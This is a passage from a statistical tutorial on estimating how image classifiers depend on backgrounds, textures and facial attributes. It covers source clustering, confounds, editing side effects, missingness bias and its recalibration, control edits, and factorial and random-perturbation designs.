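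The value r = 0.1 is an assumption. The effective number would be 846 with r = 0.02 and 147 with r = 0.3. Anyone with a classifier's answers for each image can estimate its r.

That calculation ignores the fact that each shape appears in eight images. If r is also 0.1 for two images with the same shape photograph, the design effect becomes 1 + 0.7 + 2.57 = 4.27 and the effective number falls to 300. Kim and colleagues point out that the 1,280 images are a subset of the 7,680 possible pairs of shape and texture. Making all 7,680 would raise the effective number only to 356, because they would still use the same 48 textures.

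These corrections widen the intervals of the previous section. The shape-bias score of 19.5 ± 2.9 percentage points for one ResNet-50 came from about 721 answers. If those answers were spread evenly over the sources, with r = 0.1 for both shapes and textures, the interval would be ± 4.8. Kim and colleagues also note that the test uses some source pictures more often than others, which adds to the uncertainty. If half of the textures appeared in 40 images each and the other half in 13 each, the 359 would fall to about 302.

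Two classifiers tested on the same images share much of this error, so a comparison between them can be more precise than either score. But ten papers that find a texture bias with the same 48 textures are not ten independent confirmations, because an unusually conspicuous elephant skin texture would affect all ten results.

Kim and colleagues' REFINED-BIAS replaces a set that had 10 shapes and 3 textures per category. It has 300 images in each of its 20 categories, 10 from ImageNet and the rest from the web. This largely removes the reuse of pictures, but it doesn't help with a claim about shapes in general, because the sources for that claim are the ten shape categories. If images of the same category had a correlation of r = 0.1, the 3,000 shape images would count as 97 independent images.

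### Crossed and nested sources

In a crossed design, every source supplies images for every cell. For example, the same photograph gives the cow on grass, the cow on sand and the two versions without a cow. In a nested design, each source supplies images for only some of the cells. For example, the pictures with grass might come from a farming website and those with sand from a travel website. With only one website for each background, the tester cannot separate the effect of grass from the difference between the websites, however many pictures each one supplies.

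Several sources on each side make the two separable, but at a high price. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out the reason for experiments on people, using a model that also fits image tests if a source takes the place of a person:

output = β₀ + βc + aᵢ + bᵢc + e.

Here c is ½ with the factor and −½ without it, aᵢ is source i's general level and bᵢ is again the source's departure from the average effect β. In a crossed design, aᵢ cancels, as in any paired test. In a nested design it remains, so differences between sources in lighting, sharpness or the size of the cow add to the error.

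Suppose that the standard deviation between sources is 0.2 for the general level and 0.1 for the effect, and that each source has so many images that variation among images within a source is negligible. Ten crossed sources give a standard error of 0.1/√10 = 0.032. Ten nested sources, five with grass and five with sand, give a standard error of 0.130. To match the ten crossed sources, the tester would need about 170 nested sources.

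Judd and colleagues also show that when a crossed design has only one observation per source and condition, the tester can't tell how much of the variation comes from the sources and how much from the individual images. The standard error is still right, because the differences between the sources' effects include both kinds of variation. To estimate r and decide whether to look for more photographs or make more edits, the tester needs at least some sources to supply several images to each cell.

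### Intervals from a handful of sources

When the sources are of equal size, the simplest sound method is to average the effects within each source and treat those averages as the data. Five sources give five averages, so the 95% interval uses the t-distribution's multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96. In the example with 200 images per source, this interval is typically about ± 0.13, compared with ± 0.02 from the formula that ignores sources.

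A cluster bootstrap can handle sources of unequal size and more complicated scores, such as the shape-bias ratio. Like the ordinary bootstrap, it draws with repeats allowed, but it draws whole sources and keeps all the images from each one. Li's resampling of source photographs, described earlier, worked this way. With few sources, the method understates the uncertainty. With five, there are only 126 different combinations to draw, and the bootstrap standard error of an average is about 11% too small. An interval extending 1.96 of these standard errors on either side of the average contains the true value only about 85% of the time, even if the sources' averages follow a bell curve.

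Mixed-effects models estimate the average effect and the two variances together. They can include several kinds of source, so a model of the stylised images can have one term for the shape photograph and another for the texture picture. They need enough sources to estimate the variance between sources. If five sources' averages have an estimated standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.06 to 0.29. With five sources of ten images each, and the standard deviations used above, the estimated variance between sources is zero in about a quarter of tests. The model then wrongly treats images from the same source as independent.

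The tester also has to put the right terms in the model. A model of the raw outputs that includes each source's general level, aᵢ, but not its departure from the average effect, bᵢ, treats grass as equally important in every source. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) warn that this common shortcut can lead to "catastrophically inflated" rates of false positives. Simulations in *The Importance of Random Slopes in Mixed Models for Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* show the same problem in Bayesian models. In *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, Frossard and Renaud (2020) found in a large simulation that models with too many terms gave unreliable results, as did models with too few. They also describe researchers who retracted an article about make-up on photographs of faces solely because their model had too few terms.

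In a paired image test, the tester can avoid part of the difficulty by modelling the differences d instead of the raw outputs. Subtracting cancels each source's general output level and leaves only the relevant source term, the variation in d between sources.

### Are the images fixed or random?

Psychologists typically show the same words or pictures to many people. Their usual analysis treats the people as a random sample from a wider population, but treats the stimuli as fixed, meaning that they are the only ones of interest. Someone who tests 30 nouns usually wants to learn about nouns in general, but this analysis supports conclusions only about those 30. *Stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (Baguley, 2012) traces this objection to Coleman in 1964 and to an influential paper by Clark in 1973.

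Some researchers responded by running two tests, one on each person's average and one on each word's average, and claiming a general effect if both were significant. Clark showed that this isn't enough. His alternative combined the two test statistics, F₁ for people and F₂ for words, into a lower bound for the correct one:

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂).

If F₁ and F₂ are both 6, each is significant, since the threshold is about 4 in studies of ordinary size, but min F′ is 3, which is not significant. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that the separate tests could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. They also found that min F′ is very conservative when the words differ little from one another.

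Judd, Westfall and Kenny had brought the argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), which recommends mixed-effects models as a general solution. Frossard and Renaud cite the paper for the finding that the false-positive rate can approach 100% as the number of participants grows. They illustrate it with an imaginary experiment in which many laboratories each choose some photographs, time people's responses to them and compare the photographs whose file size in bytes is odd with those where it is even. In any one selection, the odd-sized photographs will by chance be slightly easier or harder than the even-sized ones. With enough participants, nearly every laboratory would report a significant effect of file size, half in each direction.

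Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, looked for the same mistake in brain imaging. In their simulations, with 16 to 64 stimuli and 16 to 64 participants, treating the stimuli as fixed raised the false positive rate to as much as 65%, instead of 5%. They then reanalysed data from 111 people who had looked at 20 faces and 3 geometric shapes. When they treated the stimuli as fixed, the amygdala responded more strongly to faces than to shapes by 26 standard errors. When they treated the stimuli as random, the difference was 2.8 standard errors. The difference between angry and fearful faces fell from 3.3 standard errors to 0.7.

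Elsewhere in the same project, the size of the correction depended on the number of stimuli. Treating stimuli as random lowered the average test statistic by 4% for arithmetic problems drawn from a pool of more than 7,000, and by 45% for a listening task in which nearly everyone heard the same six stimuli.

The percentages from psychology do not transfer directly to an image test, which often has only one "participant", the classifier. In that case, the corresponding error is to count repeated edits as independent, and its false-positive rate depends on m and r, as in the table above. But a tester who runs forty classifiers on the same ten photographs and computes a standard error from the forty results makes the same mistake as the psychologists. Adding classifiers shrinks that standard error but provides no information about other photographs.

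A common objection is that test images are rarely a random sample. Geirhos and colleagues, for instance, chose their photographs to suit the test rather than at random. Frossard and Renaud reply that stimuli count as random if the researcher could have chosen others and wants the conclusion to cover them, even if the selection itself was not random. Westfall and colleagues add that experimenters usually choose their stimuli with great care, and that the images still count as random if others would have served equally well.

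The reply justifies including the variance between sources, but the interval still applies only to photographs chosen by the same rule. If the tester prefers clear, centred cows, the estimate may be biased for cows in general, and no term in the model will correct this. A narrow choice of sources also makes the estimated variance between them too small. Treating the photographs as fixed does not solve this, because it restricts the conclusion even further, to the photographs in the test.

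Sometimes that restriction is harmless. Westfall and colleagues give the example of a study that uses all the single-digit numbers, which leaves no others to generalise to. Baguley adds the cases of mass-produced goods that hardly differ from one another and of strong claims that one counterexample can refute. If a manufacturer claims that its classifier never uses the background, one image of a cow whose label changes when the ground is edited refutes the claim, provided that the edit changed nothing else.

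Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* (2020) extends the argument from stimuli to tasks and research sites, which researchers also tend to treat as fixed while writing as if their conclusions applied everywhere. The same argument applies to the editing program in an image test. A thousand backgrounds from one generator are still a sample of only one generator, so their spread can't be used to estimate how the results would differ with another.

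A study of a different subject suggests that the variation between methods can be large. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked language models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five prompt formats. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 12.4% was common to the formats, and the remaining 87.6% was specific to the combination of model, format and outcome. Hung estimates that it would take about 38 formats to reach a reliability of 0.80, where 1 means that a new set of formats would give the same ranking of outcomes. Three of the eight models gave too few usable answers for this analysis, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

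### One setting or images in general

Whether to collect varied sources depends on the claim. Suppose that a farmer wants to know how much a classifier relies on grass in pictures from the farm's own camera, while a software company wants to know the average over all such cameras. With the same standard deviations as before, two tests of 1,000 images give these standard errors:

| Images | For the farm's camera | For cameras in general |
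| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 from the farm's camera | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| 10 from each of 100 cameras, including the farm's | 0.095 | 0.014 |

The varied test is about seven times as precise for the company and a tenth as precise for the farmer. A mixed-effects model could reduce the farmer's 0.095 to about 0.07 by using the other 99 cameras as a guide to what is plausible. Likewise, repeating a test to check a claim about images in general requires new photographs, and *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that the repeat often needs more of them than the original had.

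In *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, Liao and Chen trained classifiers on a nine-class version of ImageNet, replaced the backgrounds of test pictures, and plotted how the output changed as the new scene became less similar to the original. Four classifiers with the same accuracy, and the same accuracy on their worst backgrounds, produced visibly different plots. However, when the researchers chose backgrounds at random, the plot for a single classifier changed from one run to the next, so people could not judge it consistently.

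Their solution is to list the things visible in the original picture, such as sky and trees, add things that often appear alongside them, and pick realistic-looking backgrounds that contain the listed items. They report that this balances variety and consistent judgements better than random choice does. Some of the added consistency presumably comes from narrowing the population of backgrounds. The narrower population suits a claim about plausible surroundings, but a classifier may pass the test and still fail on unusual images, such as a cow in a swimming pool.

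Reporting the effect separately for each source lets readers look at the sources relevant to them. Li did this for backgrounds in the horse test, and Burgert and colleagues did it for kinds of image. A single average across those kinds would have hidden the medical models' reliance on colour.

Separate figures exaggerate the differences between sources, though, because each has its own sampling error. In the test of 100 cameras with 10 images each, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10, but the 100 estimates would have a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.09/10) = 0.14. The largest and smallest estimates would mostly become less extreme if the tester photographed more cows with those cameras. Subtracting σ²(image)/m from the variance of the estimates gives the variance of the true effects. If the average effect is 0.05 and the true effects follow a bell curve, grass lowers the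 output at about 31% of cameras. That percentage matters more to somebody installing one new camera than the average effect's standard error of 0.014.

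## Confounds and side effects of editing

In the earlier example, the cut-out edge around the cow inflated the estimated effect of grass by 0.05, and adding more photographs did not remove this bias. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval would contain the true effect, given that bias and a standard deviation of 0.3 across scenes. The last column gives the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect, √(bias² + standard error²).

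| Scenes | Standard error | Intervals containing the true effect | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.055 | 85% | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 62% | 0.058 |
| 300 | 0.017 | 18% | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.05% | 0.051 |

With 100 scenes, the bias is 0.05/0.03 = 1.67 standard errors. The interval then contains the true effect with probability Φ(1.96 − 1.67) − Φ(−1.96 − 1.67) = 0.62, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. With 1,000 scenes, the bias is 5.3 standard errors, and only about one interval in 2,000 contains the true effect. If grass had no effect at all, the test would give a significant result 38% of the time with 100 scenes and almost always with 1,000.

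The standard error equals the bias at (0.3/0.05)² = 36 scenes. With more scenes than that, most of the error comes from the editing, so better edits usually reduce it more than extra photographs do.

A bias like this commonly arises when two factors occur together in the photographs, when an edit changes more than its target, or when a removal leaves an image unlike any in the classifier's training data.

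### Factors that occur together

Suppose that a confound changes the output by γ, and that it occurs in a share p₁ of the unedited pictures with grass and p₀ of those without. If the two factors do not interact, a plain comparison of the two groups is off by

bias = γ(p₁ − p₀).

For the red and green bars described earlier, the formula gives 1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2, close to the reported difference of 0.21.

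Setting the factor removes this bias, and Goyal and colleagues call the resulting average the Causal Concept Effect. They define it for a particular process for making images and assume that this process can change one concept without changing the others. That assumption can fail, for instance when two concepts are mutually exclusive.

For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and redraws it from the code and some labels. One of their two methods draws both versions from the same code, once with the factor and once without. The other compares a real picture with a redrawn version in which the factor is flipped. They checked both methods on images for which they knew the exact effect:

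| Images | Exact effect | Both versions drawn | One version drawn | Plain comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bars, red in 99% of one class and 50% of the other | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms, object in 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Rooms, object in 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |
| Digits, each with its own typical colour | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 |

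(The figures for digits are averages over ten class probabilities. Even a complete switch from one class to another changes only two of the ten, which gives an average of 0.2.)

Comparing unedited pictures overstates the effect in every row. Redrawing both versions gives an estimate within 0.05 of the exact effect. Redrawing only one can miss nearly all of the effect, as with the bars, possibly because a real picture and a redrawn one differ in sharpness and detail as well as in the factor, while two redrawn pictures have the same flaws.

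Goyal and colleagues also tested blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, where nobody knows the exact effect. They used StarGAN, a separate program for editing faces, as a reference. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, the reference effect was 0.523 and the method that draws one version gave 0.513. The reference also compares real photographs with edited ones, so the two estimates could share the same error, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

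### Skin colour and hair length

Confounding can also lead a tester to blame the wrong attribute. Earlier researchers tested three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from six countries in Scandinavia and Africa, and found the most errors for dark-skinned women. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained two gender classifiers of their own, and both made the same pattern of errors on those portraits. However, almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair, so skin colour and hair length vary together.

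Suppose, for example, that a classifier gets 20% of short-haired women and 4% of long-haired women wrong, whatever their skin colour. If 60% of the dark-skinned women and 5% of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rates are 13.6% and 4.8% respectively. The gap of 8.8 points, γ(p₁ − p₀) = 16 × 0.55, comes entirely from hair length.

To separate the attributes, Balakrishnan and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. They discarded faces that looked fake, ambiguous or younger than adult, which left 5,335 of the 8,000. On these faces, both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, and changing the skin tone made no consistent difference. The researchers also used a regression to predict the errors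 from all the rated attributes. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had effects, but the effect of skin colour was negligible.

The test on parliamentary portraits suggests fixing the problem by adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while the test on synthetic faces suggests adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all skin colours.

The finding about skin colour is not conclusive. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed afterwards that their generator tended to add earrings when it changed dark-skinned men into dark-skinned women. A classifier may use earrings as a sign that a face is female, which would lower its error rate for dark-skinned women and could hide a real effect of skin colour. They also tested only their own two classifiers, so the commercial ones may behave differently. Discarding a third of the faces also broke up many of the matched sets.

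The higher error rate for dark-skinned women in the portraits is real whatever its cause, and anyone deciding whether to use such a classifier on a similar population needs to know it. The causal estimate helps in deciding what to change.

### Edits that change something else

Image generators learn from their training photographs which features go together. If most bearded men in those photographs look serious, the two attributes may become entangled, so that a request to add a beard also removes a smile.

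Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, when testing a classifier that detects smiles. Their generator turns a list of numbers, the code, into a face. To find out how to add a beard, they trained a simple classifier to separate the codes of faces with and without beards. Moving a code at right angles to the boundary between the two groups, toward the bearded side, adds a beard. To keep the edit from also changing the smile, they chose their example faces so that smiling was equally common with and without each attribute.

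Balakrishnan and colleagues instead removed the overlap after finding the directions. Let n₁ and n₂ be directions of length 1 for hair length and apparent gender, and let c = n₁ · n₂ be their overlap. Moving one unit along n₁ changes the gender score by c. The corrected direction is

v = n₁ − c n₂,

and moving along it leaves the gender score unchanged, because v · n₂ = c − c = 0. It changes hair length by only 1 − c², so with an overlap of 0.5 the editor has to multiply the step by 1/0.75 = 1.33 to get the same change in hair. In their examples, shortening the hair made faces look more masculine before the correction but not after it. The correction works only for attributes that the tester has listed, and only as far as straight directions describe them.

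People therefore need to check the results. Five people rated each face for each of seven attributes and for how fake it looked. Including ratings of the 5,000 faces used to find the directions, workers on an online labour market supplied 520,000 ratings in about ten hours. When the ratings contradicted the generator's instructions, for example when people saw a man but the instruction was for a woman, Balakrishnan and colleagues used the ratings.

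They also found that lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which they think is probably why longer hair did not raise the error rate for men. The bias formula applies again, with p₁ and p₀ as the shares of edited and unedited faces that have the side effect. If beards were 30 percentage points more common in the long-haired versions and a beard lowered the error rate by 10 points, the beards would hide 3 points of any increase caused by longer hair.

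A regression that includes beards can subtract their effect if its form is roughly right and people rated every side effect that matters. It could not adjust for earrings, which nobody had rated. Human raters can also miss changes that affect a classifier, because very small differences in pixels can change its output.

Some factors may be impossible to edit cleanly. Denton and colleagues chose not to edit the "Male" label in their data, partly for ethical reasons and partly because the edit would have changed many features associated with gender. They recommend editing only observable features, such as beards. This also makes statistical sense, because an effect of "gender" doesn't show which of the associated features caused it. Balakrishnan and colleagues did edit apparent gender, and used the ratings to record what else had changed.

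### Removals that leave an unfamiliar image

The simplest way to remove part of an image is to paint it black, but a classifier trained on ordinary photographs has had few examples of black squares. Its output may change because of the squares rather than what they cover. Jain, Salman and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022).

In one study, researchers removed square patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 but left them out entirely for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches. When they blacked out half of each image at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the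 image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. The transformer kept its original prediction for much longer, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

The bias also affected LIME, the explanation method that removes regions of an image. Jain and colleagues generated LIME explanations using eight replacement colours. For ResNet-50, the regions that LIME ranked as most important agreed across colours little more than randomly chosen regions would. Blacking out LIME's top regions changed the label no faster than blacking out random ones. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly across colours because leaving out a patch involves no replacement colour, so this agreement is not evidence that the explanations are correct.

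Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches blacked out removed most of the problem. However, test results from the retrained network may not hold for the original, which could be the one already in use.

### Recalibrating the outputs

Two recent methods correct the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) presents the earlier one, ReCalX. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, T. A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident. ReCalX uses ten values of T, and the choice depends on how much of the image the tester has replaced. Decker and colleagues fitted each value on 2,000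 altered images, made by altering each of 200 photographs in ten ways.

The table gives the largest calibration error at any amount of replacement, where 0 is perfect:

| Classifier | Zeros, before | Zeros, after | Blur, before | Blur, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.013 | 0.416 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
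| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

A single T fitted on intact photographs raised the transformer's error from 0.262 to 0.306 when pixels were replaced with zeros. ReCalX also made explanations more stable under tiny changes to the image. Decker and colleagues tested whether the explanations had become more accurate by removing the top-ranked features and retraining, but they did this only on tabular data. For images, their evidence of better explanations is the added stability and a few examples.

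ReCalX cannot correct label flips, because dividing all the logits by the same number leaves their order unchanged. A network that classifies a partly blacked-out image of a cow as "crossword puzzle" will still give it that label, but with less confidence.

The correction can even create an effect on probability. Suppose a two-answer classifier gives "cow" a logit of 2 both before and after the grass is blacked out. The probability for the intact picture is 0.88. If ReCalX applies T = 2 to the altered picture, its logit becomes 1 and its probability 0.73, so the grass appears to have an effect of 0.15. This is reasonable if the probability is meant to express how far to trust the answer, but misleading if the tester wants to know whether the network responded to the grass.

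MCal, the later method, can change labels. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. MCal replaces the list of logits z with

Wz + b,

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of adjustments. It chooses W and b so that the corrected answer for an altered image matches the classifier's answer for the intact one. For the four classes of brain scan, this takes only 4² + 4 = 20 numbers. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would take about a million, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that the method may then overfit.

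They measured missingness bias by how far the overall frequencies of the answers shift when parts of the input are missing. On one of their three collections of medical images, correction reduced the shift from 0.170 to 0.009. For a classifier with two equally common answers, a shift of 0.170 corresponds to a change from 50:50 to about 78:22, and a shift of 0.009 to a change from 50:50 to about 57:43. Retraining still gave the best result on the brain scans, with a shift of 0.0007. MCal's good results depend on fitting a separate correction for each amount of missing image, since a single correction for all amounts usually did worse than retraining.

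MCal poses a more basic problem for a counterfactual test, because it learns to give the same prediction whatever the black patches hide. If they hide the tumour, "healthy" would be a reasonable prediction, but MCal's target is still "tumor". This matters little when the patches are random and seldom cover everything important. But if a tester fitted MCal on pictures with the cow always removed, it would learn to predict "cow" for pictures without one, and the measured effect of the cow would shrink towards zero. Testers should therefore fit MCal on random patches, not on the removals they want to study.

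### Realistic replacements and black pixels

A tester can fill the gap with something realistic instead of correcting the output. This makes the image more like the classifier's training images, but it also changes what the test measures.

Suppose an image generator fills the area under a cow with whatever usually surrounds cows, painting new grass in 80% of pictures and sand in the rest. If changing grass to sand lowers the classifier's output by 0.50, the average measured effect is only 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10. This average measures how much the original patch of ground adds to what the rest of the picture already suggests. A farmer who wants to use the classifier on a beach needs the effect of sand alone, and should set the generator to paint sand every time.

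Blacking out the ground measures what happens when the classifier loses that part of the picture, as it might if mud covered part of the lens. If the tester is worried about mud on the lens, any effect of the black pixels looking unusual is part of what the test should measure and needs no correction.

Blurring falls in between. It looks more natural than a black patch, but some of the factor remains because blurred grass is still green. In Decker and colleagues' results, blurring caused far smaller calibration errors than zeros for three of the classifiers, but about the same error for ResNet-50. If black pixels, blurring and sand all lower the output by similar amounts, the finding does not depend much on the replacement. If the amounts differ, averaging them would not answer any of these questions.

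### Control edits

A control edit repeats everything about the real edit except the change of interest. To test how sand affects the model's output, the tester can cut out the cow and paste it onto sand, then paste the same cut-out onto grass from another photograph. Both pictures have cut-out edges, so subtracting one output from the other cancels the effect of the edges if they matter equally on sand and grass. This comparison doesn't need the original photograph.

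Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used this design in ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. They pasted each object onto the background of another photograph, taken either from the same class or from a class chosen at random. These are the accuracies of two ResNet-50 classifiers:

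| Trained on | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random-class background | Controlled difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

Between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, accuracy falls by 19.9 points for the first classifier and 20.7 for the second, so without the control the two would seem to rely on the background about equally. With the control, the second relies on the background's class more than twice as much as the first. Sampling error is much too small to explain this, because with 4,050 images the 95% range for each controlled difference is at most about ±1.8 points.

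The classifier trained on all of ImageNet loses 13.9 of the 19.9 points even when the new background comes from the right class. This loss reflects the change of setting within the class as well as traces of pasting, since a dog cut out of a living room may land on a beach from another dog photograph. The controlled difference of 6.0 points may also be slightly too small. If the randomly chosen class can be the object's own, one random background in nine is from the right class, and the difference between right and wrong classes is 6.0 × 9/8, or about 6.8 points.

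Xiao and colleagues also trained a classifier on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that contained the correct object. Pasted images therefore need not be hard to classify if the network was trained on such images.

These percentages are for classifiers from 2020 or earlier and are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still use the method. In the 2026 tests described earlier, Li pasted objects back onto their own surroundings, and Mohammad and Younis used placebo edits.

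Controls can also check the editor itself. To test their image generator, Goyal and colleagues changed the digit in each picture, which should have a large effect on a digit classifier, and found an effect of 0.152 on the scale, whose maximum is 0.2. They also added a meaningless label at random to half of the pictures, which should have no effect, and found 0.003. They note that passing such a check does not prove the estimates right, although failing it suggests that they are badly wrong. Because a random label is not correlated with other features in the training data, this check cannot reveal entanglement like that between long hair and beards.

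### How large a side effect would cancel the finding?

Control edits rarely capture every side effect. A sensitivity analysis calculates how large the remaining bias would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose that 100 scenes give an average effect of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.03, so that the 95% interval runs from 0.061 to 0.179. If side effects could have moved the estimate by as much as B in either direction, the range becomes

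0.061 − B to 0.179 + B.

A bias of 0.061 is enough to bring zero into the range, and a bias of 0.12 would account for the whole estimate. With 1,000 scenes and the same estimate, it would take a bias of 0.101 to bring zero into the range. Adding more scenes cannot raise this threshold above 0.12.

The tester can compare these figures with a control edit. Suppose that pasting the cow onto different grass, which should change nothing, has an apparent effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. Subtracting this effect leaves 0.10. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the new standard error is √(0.03² + 0.01²) = 0.032 and the interval is 0.04 to 0.16. Any side effect that the control missed would have to reach 0.04 for the interval to include zero. If both estimates come from the same scenes, the tester should subtract within each scene and calculate the standard error from those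 differences.

For unedited photographs, the bias formula gives the effect a confound would need to have on the output to explain a difference of 0.12. A confound 60 points more common in the pictures with grass would need an effect of 0.2, and one 20 points more common would need an effect of 0.6. One only 10 points more common would need an effect of 1.2, which is impossible because the output is a probability. The tester can then check whether any likely confound, such as the size of the animal or the brightness of the scene, is enough more common in the pictures with grass and has a large enough effect.

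The same calculation applies to a finding of no effect. If earrings in the face study were 40 percentage points more common on the dark-skinned women than on the light-skinned women, and lowered the error rate by 10 percentage points, they would hide a skin-colour effect of 4 percentage points. Counting the earrings and editing them out of a sample of faces would show whether these numbers are realistic.

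In ImageNet-9, a same-class background probably matches the object's lighting and colours better than a random one does, so the join may be less noticeable. If this closer match raised accuracy by 6.0 points, it would explain the whole controlled difference for the classifier trained on all of ImageNet. For the other classifier, it would have to raise accuracy by 14.3 points. A tester could measure the effect by adjusting each object's brightness and colour to fit its new background and running both classifiers again.

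## Testing many factors at once

A photograph of a cow on grass also has a sky, a fence, shadows and perhaps a farmer, and a tester may want to measure the effect of each. Each added factor doubles the number of versions of a scene, because every existing version is needed both with and without it. So k factors make 2^k versions. Ten factors make 1,024, and a test with 100 base scenes would need 102,400 images. Testers therefore make only some of the versions, and their choice determines which effects they can tell apart. Testing more factors also makes a false finding by chance more likely.

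### Three factors in four cells

The smallest example adds a blue sky to the cow and the grass. A full test would have eight cells. Suppose that the tester makes only four, and that the classifier ignores the sky, so the outputs are the same as in the earlier example:

| Cow | Grass | Blue sky | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.25 |
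| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |

The design looks balanced. Each factor is present in two cells and absent in two, and any two factors appear in all four combinations. The estimated effect of the sky is the average output with it minus the average without it:

(0.05 + 0.95)/2 − (0.45 + 0.25)/2 = 0.15.

The classifier ignores the sky, so the whole 0.15 comes from somewhere else. The calculation adds the outputs for "neither" and "both", subtracts the other two and divides by two, which is exactly half of the interaction between the cow and the grass. In general, these four cells estimate

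main effect of the sky + ½ × interaction of cow and grass.

Statisticians call this aliasing. The estimate for the cow likewise includes half of the interaction between grass and sky, and the estimate for the grass includes half of the interaction between cow and sky. Ten thousand scenes in these four cells would still give 0.15 for the sky, with a tiny standard error. The other four cells would give −0.15, and averaging the two estimates would give the correct answer of zero, but that requires making all eight cells.

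With more factors, the tester can separate main effects from two-factor interactions without making every cell. For each chosen cell, the tester adds its mirror image, in which every factor is reversed. If factors are coded +1 when present and −1 when absent, the reversal flips the sign of each main effect's contribution to the output but leaves each two-factor interaction's contribution unchanged, because that depends on the product of two signs. Subtracting the mirror image's output therefore cancels the two-factor interactions and keeps the main effects.

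Three-factor interactions also change sign, so they can still distort the main effects. Ten factors have 10 main effects, 45 two-factor interactions and 968 interactions of three or more factors. Estimating the average output, the main effects and the two-factor interactions takes at least 56 cells, and the tester then has to assume that the other 968 effects are small. A classifier that recognises a cow only when the head, legs and body are all visible would violate that assumption.

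### Switching regions at random

LIME and KernelSHAP, whose factors are the regions of a single image, choose their cells at random. An image with 20 regions has 1,048,576 on-off combinations, and the software tests N of them. A combination is a list z of ones and zeros, one for each of the d regions. The software then looks for the coefficients φ that minimise

Σ π(z) [f(z) − φ₁z₁ − φ₂z₂ − … − φ_d z_d]².

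This fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, and each coefficient is the importance score of one region. The weight π(z) determines how much each altered image counts. LIME gives more weight to images that are close to the original. KernelSHAP uses

π(z) = (d − 1)/[C(d, |z|) |z| (d − |z|)],

where |z| is the number of regions left on. With 20 regions, an image that keeps only one region has a weight of 0.05, and an image that keeps ten has a weight of about 0.000001. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explain that with these weights and all 2^d combinations the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The intact image and the one with everything off get infinite weight, which forces the coefficients to add up to the difference between their outputs.

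Random switching turns aliasing into random error. In one draw, the sky may happen to be on slightly more often when the cow and the grass are both on or both off, so part of their interaction ends up in the sky's coefficient. Another draw may err in the opposite direction. With equal weights, these errors average out as N grows, unlike the 0.15 error in the fixed four-cell design.

### Too few perturbations or too few images

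Perturbations of one photograph have the same limit as repeated edits of one source photograph, because neither gives any information about other photographs. Suppose that a tester marks the grass as one region in each of n photographs and averages its coefficient. Let τ² be the variance of the true coefficient across photographs, and v/N the extra variance in each photograph from using only N perturbations. The variance of the average is

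(τ² + v/N)/n.

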